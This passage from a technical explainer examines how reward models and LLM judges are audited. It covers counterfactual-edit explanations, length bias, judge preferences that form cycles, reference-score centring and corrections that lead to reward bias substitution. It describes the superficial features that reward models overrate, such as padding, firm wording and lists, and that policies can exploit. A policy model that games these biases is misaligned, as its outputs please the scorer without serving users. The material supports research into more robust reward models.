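After training, the explainer can read a new pair and write its mechanisms without any edits. The test used 300 new pairs with three mechanisms for each. These are the results for FsfairX, with the best of three trained explainers, which is based on Qwen3-4B:

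| Source of the mechanisms | Adding raised the score | Removing lowered the score | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attributes from the earlier contrastive method | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Explainer after reward feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The explainer beat GPT-4o because of feedback from the reward model. Before that feedback, it was no better than GPT-4o. The best explainers also beat GPT-4o on the two other reward models tested, 41.4% to 35.0% on one and 45.3% to 38.1% on the other. Even so, more than half of the best explainer's mechanisms for FsfairX failed.

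The preliminary check in step 3 probably explains much of the earlier method's low result of 21.1%. Both responses in a pair are often clear or relevant, and the percentages are consistent with counting mechanisms that failed this check as failures. An edit that moved the score at random would go in the predicted direction about half the time, well above 27%, so the 21.1% does not mean that the earlier method's attributes rarely matter.

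### Why the two directions disagree

The two edits measure the feature's effect alongside different sets of other features. Adding it to the loser is like adding it first in a Shapley calculation, before any of the winner's other features. Removing it from the winner measures its effect when it is added last. In the invented function where length and formatting reinforce each other, length contributes 2 points when added first and 4 when added last.

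The gap between the two scores can be large. In one printed example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The winning response explains that a MacBook is a laptop and has no legs, while the losing response says it has four. The winning response scores 6.734 points higher.

| Mechanism | Added to the loser | Removed from the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explains what the object is before answering | +1.461 | −2.289 |
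| Clarifies the context to avoid misunderstanding | +5.562 | −0.328 |
| Describes the object's physical structure | +5.734 | −0.688 |
| Sum | +12.757 | −3.305 |

All three mechanisms pass. They account for 189% of the lead when measured by editing the losing response, and 49% when measured by editing the winning one. Adding a clarification to the losing response probably also corrected its wrong answer, while the winning response still included the claim that a MacBook has no legs after its clarification was removed. A reader who saw only the first column would think that clarifying the context is one of the main things this reward model rewards.

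The opposite imbalance also occurs. Two responses explained that red and blue make purple, one in a tidy layout and one in a chatty style, and the tidy one scored higher. Removing the chatter from the chatty response raised its score by only 0.273 points, while adding chatter to the tidy response lowered its score by 3.277.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar disagreement. They ranked the 15 attributes by how often edits to the winner flipped the preference, and again by how often edits to the loser did. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49 across three reward models and three datasets.

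Rewriting has side effects too. Let $e$ be the effect of the feature, and suppose that any rewrite also changes the score by $c$, for instance by polishing the text. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} = e + c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{remove}} = -e + c,$$

and the mechanism passes only if $e > |c|$. This protects against one kind of false result, because a feature with no effect cannot pass on polish alone. But a real effect of 0.3 points fails if polishing adds 0.5. Half the difference between the two changes, $(\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{remove}})/2$, would recover $e$ by the same cancellation that double rewriting relies on. *RewardExplainer* uses only the signs.

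The side effects cancel only when they are equal, and they often differ. In one of the paper's examples, the mechanism was asking the user which type of wave they meant. To add this question to the losing response, the rewriter replaced a stray question about waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.468 points. Removing the clarifying question from the winning response lowered its score by only 0.313. Some of the 2.468-point rise may therefore come from removing the moon question.

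Developers can reduce such problems with stricter editing. A language model rated edits from 1 to 10 for making only the intended change. With plain instructions, edits that removed a behavior averaged 7.97 and edits that added one averaged 9.38. When the relevant words were marked, the averages rose to 9.32 and 9.60. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) go further by rejecting edits that change more than one or two other concepts. However, the model they are explaining also judges which concepts have changed.

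A failed two-way test shows that the two edits did not both move the score as predicted, but the reward model may still use the feature. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to an answer that states its conclusion at the start, at the end, or both, and the winner does both while the loser does neither. Adding an opening conclusion to the loser raises its score by 2 points, but removing the winner's opening conclusion leaves its score unchanged, so the mechanism fails the test. It would also fail if the rewriter could not remove the behavior cleanly.

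A pass is also limited evidence. The test has no minimum size for score changes, so a change of 0.01 points in each direction is enough to pass. If the two edits moved the score up or down at random and independently, a feature with no effect would pass a quarter of the time.

### From single explanations to a repaired model

*RewardExplainer* looked for biases in a sample of 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. It kept mechanisms that passed the two-way test on pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the human choice, and GPT-5.5 merged these into six patterns. The paper illustrates each pattern with a change to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The reward model tends to favor versions that pad this sentence, use more formal words, repeat the user's details, bring in related topics, use firmer wording ("You should expect"), or express uncertainty in precise-sounding terms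 ("roughly 80–90% confidence").

Unlike the automated search for biases on chosen topics, this procedure starts with the reward model's apparent mistakes. Looking there is efficient, but the six patterns rest on little evidence. If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the pairs, they would come from about a dozen pairs, and some of those disagreements would reflect noise in the human choices.

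The developers then ran the same search on each of three reward models and used the patterns it found to build training data. GPT-4o added a pattern to the rejected response in existing preference pairs, and a second check confirmed that the chosen response was still better. They trained each reward model on an equal mix of these targeted pairs and ordinary ones, and trained a control version on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to superficial features.

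| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

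The repaired FsfairX scored 7.6 points higher than the original on RewardHackBench, but ordinary training data alone accounted for 4.6 of those points. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B, but hardly any for Skywork. On JudgeBench, a general test, the repaired models' scores differed from the originals' by +1.7, −1.3 and −0.4 points.

### Rivals of the same length

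The developers also summarized explanations of 100 pairs into 15 general tendencies of RM-Mistral-7B. These include favoring plain answers with little digression, but also favoring answers that expand beyond the question with background and wider implications. The same reward model could have both tendencies if directness stands out when the rival response rambles, and background stands out when the rival gives little of it.

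An auditor can keep a feature from distinguishing a response from its rival by choosing a rival that shares the feature. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, did this for length, with GPT-4 as the judge. The usual AlpacaEval procedure compares every answer to a question with the same GPT-4 reference answer, however long either is. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to each question, one in each 200-word band from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and compared each answer with the reference in its own band. The table shows how often three sets of GPT-4 answers won.

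| Instruction to GPT-4 | Usual rival, GPT-4 judge | Usual rival, people | Matched rival, GPT-4 judge | Matched rival, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

With a matched rival, the advantage of detailed answers shrank and the judge's results came within about a point of people's. The human results moved in the same direction, by between 5.6 and 18.8 points, so a quirk of the judge alone doesn't explain the larger advantage against the usual rival. People liked the concise answers less than GPT-4 did. If extra length adds useful detail, comparing against a matched rival leaves out a real advantage, much as using a long baseline gave length no credit in the invented function.

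Matching also complicates comparisons between policies. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the TÜLU 2 language model before and after DPO training. Training raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points against the usual rival, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 against rivals matched for length. They conclude that length had inflated the gains. But training also raised the average answer length from about 190 words to about 275, so many answers must have moved from the first length band to the second and faced a different rival. The smaller gains therefore reflect both the change in policy and the change of rival.

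They also scored GPT-4's concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models, and all ten scored the concise answers lowest and the detailed answers highest. FsfairX, for example, gave them average scores of −1.4, 1.8 and 2.7. The original answers' level of detail is a strength compared with the concise answers, which they beat by 3.2 points, but a weakness compared with the detailed ones, which they trail by 0.9.

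### When the ranking changes with the rival

For a reward model, changing the rival changes the explanation but cannot change the ranking of answers to one prompt, because the differences add up:

$$r(x,A)-r(x,C)=\big[r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big]+\big[r(x,B)-r(x,C)\big].$$

If a reward model scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. An LLM judge that compares two answers at a time may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, found such cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

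Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 language models on AlpacaEval and ranked them by win rate against each of the 20 in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all the rankings. Cycles on individual questions were about twice as common among three similar models (8.5%) as among three of clearly different quality (4.0%). The judge's sensitivity to which answer came first was partly responsible, but some cycles remained when order didn't affect its preferences.

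Noise alone does not seem to explain such cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to choose between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes or people in a moral dilemma. Most results were incompatible with a single ranking plus random error, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. An explanation of why an LLM judge preferred a response to one rival may therefore not hold for another rival, or even for a repeat of the same comparison.

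Win rates over many prompts can form a cycle even when a reward model supplies the scores. Suppose it ranks the answers of three policies A > B > C on the first prompt, B > C > A on the second and C > A > B on the third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two prompts out of three. Average score differences avoid this because, as on a single prompt, the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C.

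The rival's strength matters too. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 language models as the fixed rival, with five judges and about 866,000 comparisons, and found that the strongest and weakest models made the worst rivals. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help to rank the others. The ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.818 with the ranking from all possible pairs, while the one based on Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, reached 0.957. Changing the rival altered agreement with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, compared with 0.18 for changing the judge.

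Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a model of middling quality as the rival when ranking many models. If one model naturally belongs in every comparison, such as a new model that its developers want to compare with existing ones, they advise using it as the rival. In best-of-N, the natural rival is the runner-up, the response that the policy would have returned if the winner had scored slightly lower.

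## Subtracting the average score of reference responses

A single rival can be unusually good or bad, so an auditor may prefer to compare a response with the average of several others. For each prompt, the auditor samples $m$ reference responses $y_1,\dots,y_m$ from a language model, scores them with the same reward model, and subtracts their average score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x,y_j).$$

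Reference centring subtracts the average score of the reference responses from a response's score. All these scores include the same prompt offset, so it cancels. But the average also reflects how good the answers to that prompt tend to be, and the subtraction removes that too.

Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of four responses, two to prompt A and two to prompt B.

| Response | Human rating | Score | Average score of references | Centred score |
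| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| A2 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| B2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Centring doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, so A1 still scores higher than A2, and B1 higher than B2. But selecting by raw score gives A1 and A2, with an average rating of 3.5, while selecting by centred score gives B1 and A1, with an average of 3.0.

If we now add an offset of 6 to every score under prompt B, including the references' scores, the centred scores stay the same. The raw scores now select B1 and B2, which have an average rating of 1.5, so this time centring helps. Whether a developer should centre depends on how much of the score gap between prompts comes from an offset and how much from quality, and developers need outside ratings to find out.

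### Six reward models on HelpSteer

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to measure this. It keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring responses in a pool and checks their quality against labels that the reward model did not produce. Their main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. One annotator had rated each response for helpfulness, from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored the responses, and the protocol kept the top 30% (454 responses). The references were twelve responses per prompt, six from each of two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

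Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and a perfect selector would reach 3.73. Selecting by raw score gave averages of 3.20 to 3.33. Centring lowered the average for all six models.

| Reward model | Share of kept set replaced | Average rating of responses removed | Average rating of responses added | Change in average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.333 |
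| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.264 |
| URM-8B | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.150 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.066 |

The last column multiplies the share replaced by the difference between the two ratings. For the first model, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, which removes about three quarters of its advantage over random selection. DPA-Mistral-7B lost only about a seventh of its advantage. The losses appeared whether the developer kept 10% of the responses or 70%. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected responses that were worse by 0.098 and 0.215 points after centring.

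### What the average contained

Centring doesn't change the order of responses within each prompt, so the whole loss must come from how many responses each prompt contributes to the kept set. After centring, that set had 29 to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts whose answers were rated best, and 28 to 91 more from the third whose answers were rated worst.

Bradley-Terry training does not determine the offset, but the offset isn't random. Across the HelpSteer prompts, a reward model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, partly because both averages describe the same four responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the two averages from different halves of each prompt's responses, the correlation was still 0.22 to 0.31. That is fairly high, given that human ratings of the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.38.

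"Explaining Reward Model Scores Relative to a Reference Set of Responses" also splits each raw score into the reference average and the remainder, called the centred score, and fits predictors of helpfulness to these parts on half of the prompts. On the other half, the responses selected by the reference average alone had an average rating of 3.05 for the first Skywork model, compared with 2.94 for those selected by the centred score alone. The other Skywork model showed the same pattern. For these two models, knowing which prompt a response came from was more useful than knowing how far its score exceeded the reference average. Predictors that weighted both parts did about as well as the raw scores.

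HelpSteer2, a later dataset, provides a partial check of this explanation. Its prompts hardly differ in average human rating, so subtraction should remove less useful information. Subtracting the score of the one other response to the prompt lowered the six models' results by 0.01 to 0.24 points, compared with 0.19 to 0.30 for a single-response subtraction on HelpSteer. The remaining loss may be due to noise, since one response's score is a poor estimate of the average.

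A developer can also train a reward model to get the prompt level right. If the model learns from ratings $h_i$ instead of choices, its average squared error on the $n$ responses to a prompt splits into two parts. With $e_i = r_i - h_i$ for the error on response $i$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2.$$

The first part depends only on differences within the prompt, and the second compares the average score with the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one set of models on both parts, another without the second part, and a third with the average ratings shuffled among prompts. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, those trained on both parts with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those trained without the second part, and 0.111 points higher than those trained with shuffled averages. But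 the models trained without the second part were slightly better at ranking responses within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a developer who chose a filter by its accuracy on pairs would have picked one that selects lower-rated responses.

### Other references and other criteria

The size of the loss depends on which model generates the references. The next table shows how the average rating changes for each of three models, with six references per prompt.

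| Reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.359 | −0.288 | −0.256 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −0.350 | −0.251 | −0.209 |
| URM-8B | −0.242 | −0.139 | −0.088 |
| Tulu-3-8B | −0.192 | −0.183 | −0.103 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.192 | −0.106 | −0.095 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | −0.108 | −0.082 | −0.022 |

Phi's references caused the smallest loss for every reward model, and for DPA-Mistral-7B that loss could be due to chance. Many of the differences between generators are also within the margin of error. Using twelve references instead of one made no difference for the first Skywork model and reduced the others' losses by only 0.03 to 0.06 points.

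The result mostly held on two other measures of quality. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows explicit instructions, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected responses by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. On RoSE, a collection of news summaries, centring lowered the share of key facts covered by the selected summaries for five of the six models, by up to 5.2 points. For the sixth, ArmoRM, the share rose by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +1.5), which is compatible with no effect.

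It is less clear whether subtracting the average matters for the final policy. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some policies on data filtered by raw scores and others on data filtered by centred scores, and LLM judges preferred neither. But the trained policies barely beat the model they started from, and the judges often reversed their verdict when the answers were swapped, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

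These results also do not show that raw scores form an absolute scale. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of those on HelpSteer2.

### Good for this prompt or good overall

Human ratings can also be centred by subtracting the average rating of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the range of correlations across the six reward models on HelpSteer, with scores centred in the same way.

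| | Human rating | Centred human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.39 to 0.54 | 0.22 to 0.31 |
| Centred score | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

The centred score is the better guide to how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt, while the raw score better reflects whether it is good overall. An auditor who explains a centred score therefore explains only the comparison. If every response to a prompt is excellent, each gets a centred score near zero, which leaves almost no score to attribute to the features that make it excellent.

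Likewise, a feature whose effect simply adds to the score gets credit only for its difference from the references, as with any other baseline. For HelpSteer, the references generated by the two models had median lengths of 145 and 169 words, while the rated responses had a median of 60. If a reward model gave 1 point per 100 words, a typical HelpSteer response would show a length contribution of about −1 point, which would depend as much on the length of the references as on the length of the response.

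### Flattening the reward above a reference

Reinforcement learning is a different case, because there a subtraction alone makes no difference to the best policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, confirmed this in training: centred rewards gave the same results as raw ones. Their own method applies a curve after the subtraction:

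$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The formula follows from defining a good response as one that a person would prefer to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response is good with probability $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. If we want the trained policy to write each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times the probability that it is good, we can choose $u$ to match. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to the starting probabilities times $\exp(u/\beta)$, so with $\beta = 1$, $u$ has to be $\log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$.

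Far below the reference, $u$ rises by almost one point for each point of raw score, and above the reference the curve flattens. Going from 4 points below the reference to 2 points below adds 1.89 to $u$, but going from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11. If adding a list to a response caused each of these increases, an attribution for $u$ would give the list about 17 times as much credit in the first case. Where the reference lies determines which responses fall on the steep part of the curve.

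For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues suggest using the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt as the reference score, which the policy can reach but usually doesn't. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that", since a refusal is already harmless enough. In their experiments, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy. The trained policies also relied less on two shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

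Flattening the curve without a meaningful reference made training worse. Setting the reference to zero for every prompt meant that each prompt's offset determined where the curve flattened, so the curve could flatten for a high-offset prompt before its answers were good.

The choice also affects how a developer combines several rewards. Suppose one response beats the helpfulness reference and the harmlessness reference with probability 0.9 each, and a second beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. After subtracting the reference scores, the raw scores add up to 4.39 for both responses. The sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first, because it has an 81% chance of beating both references (if the two judgements are independent), compared with 45% for the second.

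### A reward model that reads the reference

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced POLAR, a reward model with the comparison built in. It takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and returns one number for the candidate.

POLAR's first training stage uses no human judgements. One language model generates two responses to a prompt and another model generates a third. POLAR learns to score the pair from the same model above a pair from different models. In the second stage, people rank three responses. The best becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst.

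On a test of this kind, with the top-ranked response as the reference, the 7-billion-parameter version chose correctly in 81.0% of science and technology cases, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. Dou and colleagues gave the conventional models a fair chance to use the same information by also testing them with the reference in the prompt and reporting the better result.

Using reference responses explains only part of POLAR's advantage over a conventional reward model in training a policy. Before training, the policy averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks. It reached 59.7 with a conventional reward model of the same size, 60.8 with one that was given references but skipped POLAR's first training stage, and 63.2 with the full method. Training the policy to imitate the references instead resulted in a score of 56.4.

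Changing the references can change the order of responses to a prompt under POLAR, but not under centring. Centring subtracts the same number from every response's score, while POLAR scores how well a candidate matches the reference. If a user asks for a poem, a rhymed candidate may come first when the reference is a sonnet and last when the reference is free verse. An explanation of a POLAR score therefore has to include the reference, even when it only covers the ranking of answers to one prompt.

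References of this quality cost money because someone has to write or check them. Preliminary tests by Dou and colleagues suggest that a reference taken from another prompt with similar reasoning may also work.

### A style defined by other models

For some features, the comparison starts before anyone looks at the reward. An auditor can count the words in a single response, but "sounds like Qwen" has meaning only relative to how other models write. Fein and colleagues define such a feature using the probability that a language model $m$ gives to a response:

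$$s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes in } y}, \qquad \Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p.$$

A response full of stock phrases is easy for every model to predict, so $s_m$ alone mostly measures how ordinary the text is. The difference between $s_m$ and the other models' median score measures how much better model $m$ predicts the response than they do. The panel had ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Fein and colleagues calculated the correlation between $\Delta s_m$ and the reward for 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts, using the same five reward models as their other tests. The table shows the average size of the correlation over all ten language models, then the values for four of them.

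| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 |

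The average correlations are near 0.1, but some individual models have correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value. Squaring these values suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models favor styles familiar from their training data. The Qwen2.5-7B column gives some reason to doubt this, because all five reward models favor its style, including DeBERTa, which is older than Qwen2.5. DeBERTa may have learned from similar text by other models, or Qwen2.5-7B may be better than the rest of the panel at predicting good answers, in which case the correlation would partly reflect quality.

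The choice of panel could also matter. If a response scores −0.60 under Qwen2.5-7B and the median of the other models is −0.70, it counts as Qwen-like by 0.10. If the other models were close relatives that also scored −0.60, the difference would disappear. Fein and colleagues tried several smaller panels, including one without Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the median with the mean. They found statistically significant correlations with every change. This is a modest test, because with 4,800 responses even a correlation of 0.03 is significant. It shows that some link between style and reward remains when the panel changes, but the size or sign of the correlation for a particular model could still differ.

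The panel median also doesn't remove the prompt offset from the reward. As with the pooled length correlations, prompts with high offsets could create a correlation if their answers happen to suit one model's style. Each prompt in this dataset has two responses, so an auditor could check for this by correlating the difference in their rewards with the difference in their $\Delta s_m$.

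## The responses auditors score and the responses training produces

The style correlations, like most of the earlier measurements, describe responses that auditors collected before anyone trained a policy on the reward model. Training changes which responses the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues show that when a developer finds a bias in audit data, removes it from the reward, and checks the correction on the same data, the trained policy may replace the old bias with another one. They call this reward bias substitution.

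### Linear reliance

An auditor describes each response by several features, such as length and stated confidence, and collects their values in a vector $\Phi$. Write $\tilde R$ for the learned reward. Its linear reliance on the features is the set of weights $g$ for which the weighted sum $g^\top \Phi$ fits $\tilde R$ best over the audit distribution, in the least-squares sense:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi \tilde R].$$

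The term $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\tilde R]$ measures how strongly each feature varies with the reward, and the inverse matrix corrects for correlation between the features. Suppose $\tilde R = L + C$, where length $L$ and confidence $C$ have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation −0.5. Taken alone, each feature seems to add only 0.5 points per unit, because responses that are high on one tend to be low on the other. Multiplying by the inverse matrix recovers the correct coefficient of 1 for each feature.

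Linear reliance depends on the reward model, the feature list and the audit distribution. If the auditor leaves confidence off the list, the reliance on length drops to 0.5, even though the reward model is the same. If the reward is curved, like the function that peaks at 300 tokens, a different set of audit responses can reverse the sign of the reliance.

To remove the bias towards feature $i$, a developer can subtract its measured contribution:

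$$\tilde R' = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

On the audit data, the reliance on feature $i$ is now exactly zero, and the reliance on every other listed feature is unchanged. A second audit on the same data will therefore always show that the correction worked.

### How a correction to length can raise confidence

As before, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta)$. This probability depends on the starting policy but not on the audit distribution. That matters in an invented example, adapted from one by Lamparth and colleagues, where responses have a length $L$, a stated confidence $C$ and an accuracy $A$. The developer wants only accuracy, but the reward model has learned $\tilde R = L + C + A$. The three features are independent in the audit data, so the auditor measures a reliance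 of 1 on each and subtracts $L$.

In the starting policy's responses, each feature again has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the features are related. Longer responses contain more caveats, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. They are also a little more accurate, with a correlation of +0.3. If the features follow a normal distribution, the best policy's average features are $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of correlations and $c$ holds the reward's weights. With $\beta = 1$, the averages are:

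| Feature | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the corrected reward | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 |

Confidence rises after the correction even though the reward for it stays at 1 point per unit. Under the original reward, the policy gained 1 unit of confidence from that reward but lost half a unit because the reward for length made its responses longer and more cautious. The correction removed this half-unit loss.

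To see the change, the developer has to compare the average features of the two policies' responses. Measuring linear reliance again on the trained policy's responses would not reveal it, because the reward is linear and the result would be 0, 1 and 1 on any set of responses.

The correction also narrows the spread of the scores, which acts like a stronger penalty. On the audit data, the standard deviation falls from 1.73 to 1.41. If the developer multiplies the corrected reward by 1.22 to restore the original spread, accuracy falls by 0.08 instead of 0.3, but confidence rises by 0.72 instead of 0.5. Most of the accuracy loss in the table therefore comes from weaker optimization. A benchmark that checks only rankings cannot detect this effect, so Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to report the spread of scores before and after a correction.

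### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward rose and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed. A feature is unwanted if changing it alone does not affect the true reward.

| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
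| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Some of these labels can mislead. A correction that shortens responses and changes nothing else counts as having no effect, even if the developer wanted shorter responses. Any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, counts as substitution or contamination, so a correction that also reduces a second bias gets the same label as one that makes the second bias worse.

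Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case subtracting a fraction of the amount would improve on the original reward. Or the feature may have carried useful information, in which case subtracting any fraction of the amount won't help. The developer can tell which by training policies with several fractions between 0 and 1.

Another class, sensitivity to the audit distribution, covers corrections whose outcome depends on the audit data used to design them. Lamparth and colleagues give an example in which the reward contains the square of the targeted feature. An audit centred on the starting policy's average measures a reliance of +1.0, while one centred 1.5 standard deviations lower measures −1.4. The developer therefore subtracts the feature after the first audit and adds it after the second. With the same reward model and starting policy,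 the true reward falls by 0.10 after the first correction and rises by 0.14 after the second.

### One audit and four outcomes

The insufficiency theorem states that no score calculated from the audit data alone can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers accuracy, win rates, correlations and linear reliance, and it holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit response.

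To prove it, Lamparth and colleagues keep the audit data, the two rewards, and $\beta$ fixed and change only the starting policy. The reward model is the one in the example, so each audit score is the same in all four rows below.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
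| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes follow from $\Sigma c/\beta$. Removing length from the reward changes each feature's average by minus its correlation with length. The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the middle rows have −0.5, so in the proof the second unwanted feature falls instead of rising. The argument is the same with either sign, but only the negative one gives substitution in the everyday sense, where one unwanted feature rises as the other falls.

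The theorem shows that identical audits can precede different outcomes, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the starting policy. An auditor who samples responses from the starting policy and knows $\beta$ can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each response by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$.

This works poorly when training moves the policy far from where it started. In the example with $\beta = 1$, 10,000 weighted responses are about as informative as 740 responses from the trained policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are less informative than a single such response, because a few extreme responses carry nearly all the weight.

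A matching sufficiency theorem shows that the changes in the averages determine the class if the evaluator also has the responses of both trained policies, the true reward and a list of the unwanted features. The proof is short because these changes define the classes. It assumes that rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses, that no listed feature duplicates others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that the last condition can fail. For example, a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks.

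The true reward is the hardest requirement to meet, so developers have to use a judge or a test instead. Whether a correction looks harmful can depend on that choice.

### A length penalty in training

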